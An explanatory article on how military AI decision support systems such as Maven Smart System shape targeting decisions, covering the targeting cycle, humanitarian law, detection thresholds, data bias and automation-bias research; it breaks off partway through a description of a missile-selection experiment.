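# How military decision support systems influence human decisions to use force

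## What is a military decision support system, and which decisions does it serve?

A military decision support system (DSS) is a computer tool that collects, displays, analyses or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a person who keeps the authority to decide. Armed forces use these tools in maintenance, supply and personnel management as well as in combat. In combat, they help officers find possible targets, check what those targets are, choose weapons and judge the results of an attack. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote. For example, a formula calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. An AI-DSS does some of its work with language models or with machine learning, in which software derives patterns from large sets of examples.

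Outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision support system contains AI. One example is Kropyva, an app that a Ukrainian volunteer group wrote in 2014. A scout enters the coordinates of an enemy position on a tablet, and the app does the ballistic calculations and sends them with the coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. Reportedly, 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) of what was publicly known by September 2024. It is uncertain whether tools like this contain any AI, and some experts call them traditional software. The three researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, and they see many instances in which the software appears to weaken it.

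### Support tools and autonomous weapons

*Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which a crew launches towards an area. It circles there until its sensor picks up the signal of an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes without anyone approving the attack on that particular target.

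Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI decision support system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it is used to order a strike. Image-recognition models find a possible target in drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around it on the user's screen. The user selects the box, compares the time to strike, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach the target, picks one and orders the strike. If the user does nothing, no strike follows.

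Military writers call this arrangement, in which a person must approve any use of force, a human in the loop. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that can act by itself, and may step in to stop it. Some systems allow both arrangements. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which entered service in the 1980s, included programs that could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically, but only when operators switched that mode on. With the mode off, the same radar and screen help a person decide whether to fire. Whether a human is in or on the loop therefore depends on how the crew runs the system as well as on how engineers built it. Nadibaidze and her co-authors stress that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement, since a person can approve a recommendation without examining it.

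### Six functions

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a July report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the fullest recent description of what an AI-DSS does. They found no single clean definition in the literature, so they proposed six functions that a system must perform, all six, to count as an AI-DSS. The functions are easiest to follow through the work of one staff officer, such as the fires officer of an army corps, who plans artillery and missile attacks for a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers.

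To *ingest* is to take in many kinds of data and keep them connected and current. These include sensor reports, imagery, the positions of friendly units, weather, ammunition stocks, written orders, and even social media posts and military chat. The fires officer no longer has to gather them from separate terminals. To *generate* is to draw from this data what a given user needs. The fires officer gets a list of likely threats, their priority for attack and the friendly units best placed to attack them. A supply officer, working from the same data, would get a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition.

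*Enable* covers tools that let users build their own displays and reorganise their work, for example by running two checks at once instead of one after the other. *Automate* covers the steps that follow a decision. Once a human approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the right artillery unit, and it can draft the accompanying reports. *Share* means passing all or part of the store to other authorised users, filtered by secrecy level and trimmed for those with poor connections. *Interface* means exchanging data directly with older military systems. The Army's Maven connects to the software that commands its artillery, so nobody has to retype coordinates. This saves time and avoids retyping errors, but it also removes a step that gave one more person a reason to look at the coordinates.

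Of these functions, ranking targets shapes a decision to attack much more directly than formatting a report does, but a list of functions doesn't show this difference. Nadibaidze and her colleagues sort systems by output instead: some describe what sensors have recorded, some predict what an adversary will do or who a person is, and some prescribe a course of action, meaning one possible plan for reaching a military aim. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets, and argue that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, merges satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data and can alert users when a condition they have set is met. An objection to software that recommends individuals for attack may not apply to an alert that a ship has left port. But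 the two tasks are hard to separate inside a headquarters, where officers nominate targets based on intelligence that other officers have processed.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries organise the use of force as a targeting cycle, a repeating sequence in which they set aims, find and check targets, choose weapons, strike and assess the result. The American version for planned air attacks, the joint air tasking cycle, routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time. It takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of the day's flying, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out its stages from US doctrine. An enemy ammunition depot would pass through them roughly as follows.

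Between 72 and 60 hours before execution, the joint force commander states what the campaign should achieve, and the air commander's staff turn this into a directive. At this stage, they do not consider the depot, except perhaps as part of an aim such as cutting off the enemy's artillery.

Target development and nomination take up the next 24 hours. Intelligence analysts establish what the building is, who uses it and what stands around it. One of the forces under the joint commander then nominates it, or puts it forward as a candidate target. Staff from the different forces argue over its rank on a common list, which the joint commander or a delegate approves. Analysts can use detections from image-recognition software at this stage, but staff have coordinated largely through spreadsheets and slides. Different commands end up with different versions, and a mistake about which one is current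 can kill civilians or friendly troops.

Between 48 and 18 hours before execution, in a stage that overlaps with target nomination, specialists choose a weapon based on whether the commander wants the depot out of use for a while, out of use for good, or its contents destroyed. Planners then match the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts, radar jamming and refuelling tankers. CSET researchers think software could do much of this matching, much as parcel companies schedule deliveries. They found several digital aids already in Air Force use, some with AI, but none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

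Over the next six hours, staff at the air operations centre write the air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period, along with call signs, radio frequencies and airspace rules. An older Air Force program has supported this work for decades. While the crews fly, officers at the centre follow events and can redirect or cancel a mission. Afterwards, analysts compare imagery and pilots' reports to judge the damage. They already use Maven, among other tools, to do this, and their assessment informs the next list.

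Some targets appear too late for this process. A separate procedure, dynamic targeting, keeps a small number of aircraft on call for them, and this is where a system that puts everything on one screen changes the work most. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the steps in public in March 2026. A few mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, and the detection moved into a workflow. The software then proposed ways to strike the object, and the user selected one and acted on it. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Stanley's account and a former senior defence official, who called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it led viewers to conclude, wrongly, that AI was running the war with Iran. The demonstration shows that one user can go from detection to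 strike order without leaving the program, but not how many other people check the target along the way in a real headquarters.

Final approval is therefore one decision among many, and most of the work comes before it. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whom Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A commander who approves the strike on the depot relies on earlier judgements that it is a depot, that it is still in use and that the houses beside it are empty. Software can be used at any of these points, including ones that nobody would call a decision to use force.

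### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies equally to attacks planned with or without software. Three of its duties matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or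 the harm would be excessive.

In the depot's case, distinction depends largely on the analysts who identified the building. Proportionality requires commanders to estimate how many people a given bomb would kill, which software can help them do. They must then weigh that number against the military gain, for which there is no agreed unit. The duty of precaution lasts until the weapon lands or nobody can stop it any more. The ICRC holds that humans remain legally responsible for all three, whatever tools they use.

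### How much of the task does the machine do?

"Human in the loop" refers to one point in a long process. To describe the process in more detail, engineers most often use a model from general research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

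For the degrees, the model draws on a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan had worked out with William Verplank in 1978. At the bottom the computer offers no help. A little higher it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. At the top it decides and acts without regard to the human. The level of automation is thus how much of the task the machine does, and a system has four such levels, one for each stage. Applied to the two systems described earlier, the model gives roughly this picture:

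| Stage | Maven Smart System | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software merges many data feeds on one map | Sensor searches for radar signals |
| Analysing information | Software labels possible targets; people review the labels | Software checks whether a signal matches an enemy radar |
| Selecting an action | Software ranks weapons for a strike; a person chooses | Software picks the radar to attack |
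| Carrying it out | Software transmits the order after approval | The weapon dives without approval |

The columns differ most in the lower two rows. In the upper two, a support tool can be about as automated as a weapon that needs no one's permission. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His assurance covers the selection of an action, but not how much of the acquisition and analysis a machine has done before the human decides. A person who picks from a list of three targets may never learn which target would have been fourth.

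Critics of the model object that its single scale, from "human does everything" to "computer does everything", suggests that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. A good display may instead give an operator more control than before. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who moves from searching video to checking yellow boxes still looks at video, but for a different purpose, and can make different mistakes.

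### From radar screens to Maven

Militaries first used computers for these decisions in air defence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began to run SAGE, a network of large digital computers that merged reports from many radars and drew the tracks of aircraft on screens, where operators decided which to intercept. Wood and colleagues date decision support systems proper to the 1970s, when programs relied on complex decision trees to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. Patriot and Aegis followed in the 1980s. Over the past decade or so, developers have turned to machine learning. To build a system that recognises tanks, for example, they train a model on many labelled images of tanks instead of writing out a tank's features.

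The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply this method to drone video. By 2019, the Pentagon had more than four million hours of video and far too few people to watch it. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir became the main contractor. The original software found and labelled objects, which is analysis in the four-stage model. Maven Smart System now also recommends weapons and transmits orders, so in less than ten years the program has expanded beyond analysis into selecting and carrying out actions.

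Adoption of the system was slow at first. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, tried it in August 2020 and the test did not go especially well. But by 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, with a small fraction of the staff that comparable work had needed in 2003. Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five of the 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command was using the system. That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a program of record by the end of September, which gives it a standing place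 in the defence budget.

The number of Maven users has grown about twentyfold in little more than two years. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported about 20,000 users, citing the head of the agency then managing the program. CSIS dates that figure to May 2025, so the total a year earlier would have been about 5,000. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the system had about 50,000 users in January and had passed 100,000 since the war with Iran began. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. None of these counts separates people who work on strikes from people who use the same map to follow weather, transport or supplies, so they measure how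 widely the software is used better than they measure its role in decisions to use force.

Other countries are buying Maven or building their own systems. NATO allies already use Maven, and Poland has signed a contract for it, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 30 November 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry worked with NATO partners to create Delta, which gives commanders a live map of the battlefield that they use to plan attacks. Israel has used Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. China is experimenting with AI-DSS for battlefield and strategic decisions.

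## What does the system do to information before a person sees it?

In a hypothetical example, a satellite photographs a long truck parked beside a warehouse. The truck may carry a ballistic missile, or it may be a crane. Some minutes later, an officer in a headquarters sees a yellow box marking it on a map. As far as outsiders know, Maven Smart System follows these steps to get from the photograph to the box. The most detailed public account is the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in 2023 by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a serving targeting officer. It describes a tool called Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting, which searches satellite images for military equipment and puts what it finds on Maven's map.

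The system drops some information at every step, according to rules chosen earlier, often by someone other than the officer looking at the map.

### Collecting the images

Staff decide where to point satellites before any software runs. The XVIII Airborne Corps uses commercial and government satellites, some with ordinary cameras and some with radar, which works at night and through cloud. An image taken at nine shows where a truck was, but not who drove it there or whether it left at ten. Anyone who later uses the image is assuming that little has changed since it was taken.

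Commanders also choose areas to watch, partly based on earlier detections. This is reasonable, but it can distort the picture. A place with many detections gets more images, which produce more detections, while another place looks quiet because nobody is watching it. In its advice to commanders on these systems, CSET calls this skewed data and lists sensor availability and enemy deception among the causes.

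Some information exists but never reaches the tool. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at the data software would need to plan air missions and ammunition supply, and found much of it in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units. When data is missing, an officer could easily see a blank area on the map and assume nothing is there.

### Finding and naming the object

Analysts can't look through all the images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. So image-recognition models search the images first. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over this part of Maven in 2023, and its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, outlined the process in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. After developers train a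 model on labelled images, it produces detections from new ones. In most such software, a detection is a rectangle, a category and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the object fits the category.

The software then *filters* the detections, showing only those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60 and the truck scores 0.58, no box appears, and the officer can't tell the car park from an empty one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Maven's users can choose which algorithms to run on their data. It is not publicly known who sets the thresholds.

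*Fixed categories* limit the labels a model can give a box. The corps tested its models on missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, among other things. If a model has a category for launchers but none for cranes, it will either draw no box around a crane or give the box the wrong label. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the program's first models had learned from pictures of weddings and mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. A crane labelled "launcher" is harder to catch than a cloud labelled "school bus". The wrong label can also lead an officer to work out how to hit the object, when "long truck, type unknown" would have prompted the officer to find out what it was.

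A system can classify an object correctly and still leave out the information that matters most. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the case and notes that the US military rejected Barakat's claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but this kind of detection can't establish whether the people inside were fighters.

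Detection software can also protect people. Manson describes how US forces were about to strike a farmer crossing a field. They called off the strike in time, but they took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, whom the software had spotted very quickly.

Analysts accept or reject the model's detections, and developers use their answers to improve it. This corrects false alarms better than misses, because analysts review only what the model detected. To find the misses, somebody has to search the rest of the image, which is the work the tool is meant to save. The software puts its detections on the map once it has processed an image, before analysts have vetted them. The whole staff can see them at once, including the officer who passes targets to the artillery.

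### Joining it to other records

Maven then shows the detection alongside other information about that location. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Suppose the truck now appears next to a radio signal from last night and a five-year-old entry that lists the warehouse as a military store. Together they look convincing, even if the signal came from something else or the warehouse is no longer a military store. An outdated record like this reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Copied entries can also mislead, because one analyst's old judgement then appears in two databases and looks like confirmation.

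Merging the sources saves staff time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. But people who fetch each record themselves can notice its date and origin. A merged map needs to show this information where users will see it, and so do the summaries that language models now write of some documents.

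### Putting targets in order

The detection next goes to Target Workbench, the part of Maven where staff prioritise targets. They work from three documents that the commander has approved. One lists the kinds of enemy target whose loss would most help the commander's plan succeed. Another sets how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it, and the third sets out how and when to attack each kind of target. The commander therefore chose the rule for launchers in general, before anyone had seen this truck.

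*Ranking* steers choice because staff with limited time and ammunition start at the top. It also puts unlike things in a single order. Suppose a program multiplies a target's military value by the model's score. This formula and its numbers are invented, since nobody has published Maven's. The truck, as a possible launcher, has a value of 10 and a score of 0.61, which gives 6.1. A gun has a value of 6 and a score of 0.95, which gives 5.7, so the truck ranks first even though its identification is more doubtful. If someone had valued launchers at 9, the truck would get about 5.5 and the gun would rank first. The officer on duty would see a different target at the top without knowing that anyone had changed a number.

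Maven also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could make the strike. It shows easily measured figures for comparing them, such as distance and fuel. CSIS reports that the same interface shows where civilians are. But a user who sorts weapons by speed has to consider the people living next to the target separately. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares the list of suggested targets to a food delivery app that recommends what the customer is likely to want.

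### On the screen

Commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images. Now they get them in minutes, with detections already marked, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A commander may therefore never see an image before the system has marked it.

Presentation can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. Wood and colleagues raise this as a basic problem for decision support, citing a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In its best-known experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it. The experiment tested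 the effect of wording on civilians, so it doesn't show how much a feature of a map display, such as a yellow box, affects officers.

The box can also hide uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.60, a truck that scores 0.61 and one that scores 0.98 both qualify. If the display draws the same box around both, the officer can't see the difference in their scores. Cukor's original idea was even simpler. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that it was a white dot on a map, which a user could click to take the coordinates and attack. A dot can show precisely where something is even when nobody has firmly identified it.

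Early users could see some of the software's uncertainty. In Somalia, it judged each frame of drone video separately, so boxes flickered on and off as the model found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and stopped using the tool, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The flicker was also a sign that the detection was unreliable. A specialist in drone video then worked with the analysts on how to use the tool. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob could cover whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder, which might be a weapon.

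Displaying the confidence score next to each detection would help only if the score were reliable. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Users can read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that a detection is right only after testers have confirmed that about nine in ten detections with that score are right, in conditions like those in which the force will use the model.

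Maven also adjusts the data and the interface to each user's role and security clearance, so a commander and an analyst discussing the same truck may be looking at different information.

### The click

In the March 2026 demonstration, Stanley showed how to move a detection into a targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", as Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes him. The detection is then called a nominated target, though the evidence for it may not have changed. Central Command prefers to say that its AI tools generate "points of interest", a military term for everything before the decision to target.

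The *default option*, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes, can determine whether a strike goes ahead. A distracted officer who does nothing prevents the strike if the software waits for approval, but allows it if the software proceeds unless someone objects. Maven requires approval, so its default at the last step is not to strike.

Earlier defaults can also limit when software is used. Most fixed targets, such as bases, come from lists that people have built up over decades, and reviewers look at them again in the day or two before a strike. Former officials told Albergotti that if a reviewer notices something odd, image-recognition software is commonly used to compare old and new pictures. If nobody notices anything, the entry stays on the list without that comparison, even though it would be most useful where a person has overlooked a change.

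Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system then makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a person took part. By 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A human still made the final decision to strike.

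### What a threshold does to a list

In an invented example, a model searches a region with 100,000 objects, 1,000 of them military. With a lenient threshold, it finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000. With a strict one, it finds 50 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects flagged | 900 | 500 |
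| Other objects flagged | 4,950 | 198 |
| Length of the list | 5,850 | 698 |
| Share of the list that is military | 15% | 72% |
| Military objects missed | 100 | 500 |

A 5 percent error rate sounds low, but most of the lenient list is wrong because other objects outnumber military ones 99 to 1. Statisticians call the share of military objects the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of military objects that the model finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then the share of the list that is right is

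*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a training ground where half of the 100,000 objects are military, the same model with the same lenient threshold would flag 45,000 military objects correctly and 2,500 other objects wrongly, so about 95 percent of the list would be right. The list is more accurate only because more of the objects are military. This is a reason to be careful with results from exercises, where military equipment may be much more common than it is around a city.

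The commander receives a list in both cases, and which threshold is better depends on how carefully people check it. A lenient threshold is reasonable if analysts examine every entry and throw out the mistakes, but dangerous if entries move towards a strike after a quick look. The strict threshold misses 500 military objects, some of which may fire on the attacker's own troops. These are also unlikely to be a random half. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. The list therefore probably leaves out the objects the enemy has hidden best, which would mislead the commander about the kind of forces the enemy has as well as their number.

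CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. US officials have similarly told Manson that they would accept more recognition errors from armed drones in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave than in a city. That seems right, but it means that choosing a threshold is partly a decision about how much danger to impose on civilians, and a commander who doesn't know the setting can't make that decision.

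### How accurate is Maven?

Accuracy alone can be misleading. In the invented region, a program that flagged nothing would classify 99 percent of objects correctly. The lenient model would classify only about 95 percent correctly, although it finds nine in ten military objects.

The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which the software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, crediting Pentagon data in Bloomberg's report, repeated the figures in 2026 as if they applied to objects in general. The figures are out of date because developers have since replaced and retrained models. They also came without a false-alarm rate, so they can't show what share of Maven's yellow boxes were right. Nor do they measure how well an analyst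 and the software perform together, which is how the corps uses it.

No newer public accuracy figure seems to exist. Officials mostly publish information about speed. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an NGA official said that latency, the delay in running images through the models, had improved by 80 percent in a year. Whitworth said in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). NGA promises "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but outsiders can't test a claim that vague.

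The agency has also begun to accredit models, and by 2025 it had approved two, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation examines how developers built and tested a model, as Whitworth explained in Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. This check is useful, but it doesn't give the public an error rate.

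*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the longer version of Shabibi's investigation, examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against claims that Maven made strikes more precise, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

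### Bias in data and labels

A model works best on the kinds of things shown in its training images. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans found that their models performed poorly on snow and on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and developers retrained models overnight. They narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps likewise told Probasco's team that performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they had worked with developers to improve it. In both cases people noticed the problem and could reach an engineer. A less experienced unit might see fewer detections and conclude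 that there were fewer tanks.

Retraining a model quickly is harder when examples are rare. CSET says that data about combat is scarce, and that data about human behaviour is especially hard to use because it is indirect and varies between populations. The Somalia models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of the country. But drones film where their operators send them, so the footage probably overrepresents places already under suspicion.

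Labels also involve judgements. Someone has to decide whether a tank without a turret counts as a tank or as wreckage, and the model will apply that decision thousands of times. "Unusual" is a vaguer label. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack, algorithms scan satellite images for anomalies and flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The trucks are there, but calling them unusual depends on what somebody decided was normal for that town, and in wartime an aid delivery could look the same. Labels for people, as in Israel's scoring of people in Gaza, are even harder to verify because no image can confirm that someone belongs to an armed group.

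Analysts' corrections later become training material too. In June 2023 the XVIII Airborne Corps held an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour", designed to stress analysts by feeding them thousands of detections. The NGA and the Army's research laboratory collected the results to improve future models. If a tired analyst in such an exercise accepts a crane as a launcher and nobody catches the error, developers may train the next model on that label as if it were correct.

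## When do people accept or reject a machine's advice?

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose software labels a long truck in an image as a launcher. An analyst who accepts the label when the image actually shows a crane's arm makes an error of commission. An analyst makes an error of omission by missing a real launcher that the software failed to mark, but that the analyst would have found in an unmarked image. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which the analyst rejects a correct label despite having good reason to believe it.

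The aim is calibrated reliance: trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Sometimes that means deferring to it completely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

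A single mistake is therefore weak evidence of bias. Suppose the analyst identifies 80 percent of trucks correctly, the software identifies 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the software will be right in 18 percent of cases, and only the analyst in 8 percent. An analyst with no other information does best by always accepting the software's answer, even though this means giving up a correct answer in that 8 percent of cases. Anyone who investigated one of those cases would find a person who dropped a sound judgement because of a computer. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to know how accurate both the person and the software were, or compare people who had the aid with people who didn't.

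### A simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made the second kind of comparison. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each sat alone at a computer. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students with the aid that it was fallible, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

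Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 on which it failed. The abstract's statement that students without the aid outperformed those who had it applies only to those 12 events. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. Every event in the simulator counted the same, but for an analyst, finding eleven launchers sooner may not make up for wrongly accepting six cranes as launchers.

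### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that people skip checking an aid that is usually right because checking takes time and attention. Skitka tested this against a rival idea, that people look at the other evidence but discount it because it doesn't come from a computer. Seventy students imagined they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. For each of 18 choices, they read how often the computer and the gauges were right. On average they chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and dismissed them.

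People monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't fix it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

These experiments give less support to a more popular explanation, that people defer to a source that seems expert. The students in the simulator guessed that their aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed most of its wrong ones. Deference may matter more where users have no gauge to look at, or can't tell how the software reached its answer.

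Another cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person meets pulls later judgements towards it. In targeting, that answer often comes from software, which marks images before analysts see them. An analyst who reads "launcher" is likely to look for the features of a launcher. Anchoring affects professionals too. Wrong suggestions from clinical software have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The first answer may even alter what people remember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots using airline-style automation in a simulator and found that, when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer could likewise sincerely but wrongly say after a strike that the image had clearly shown a launch tube.

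People may also accept a machine's advice because it diffuses responsibility. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine partly to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong. Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after the session, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

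In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The second student had less time to watch the gauges because they also had to do multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties. Among Mosier's professional pilots, those who felt personally accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Naming a responsible officer in a regulation may therefore reduce errors less than intended, unless the officer already feels responsible.

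Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause and one cure, usually more training. Errors of omission, for example, can follow from a reasonable inference. If an alarm usually sounds when something is wrong, its silence is evidence that nothing is, so it is reasonable for a person to look less closely when the alarm is silent. That person will still miss whatever the alarm missed.

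### Choosing a missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the controller would have to choose which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend a missile.

In one experiment, 64 engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and received a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made two decisions. For one decision, the table also had circles beside the candidate missiles, filled in to show how well each missile suited the target according to an algorithm. Half of the students also had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong, so the experiment directly tested calibrated reliance.

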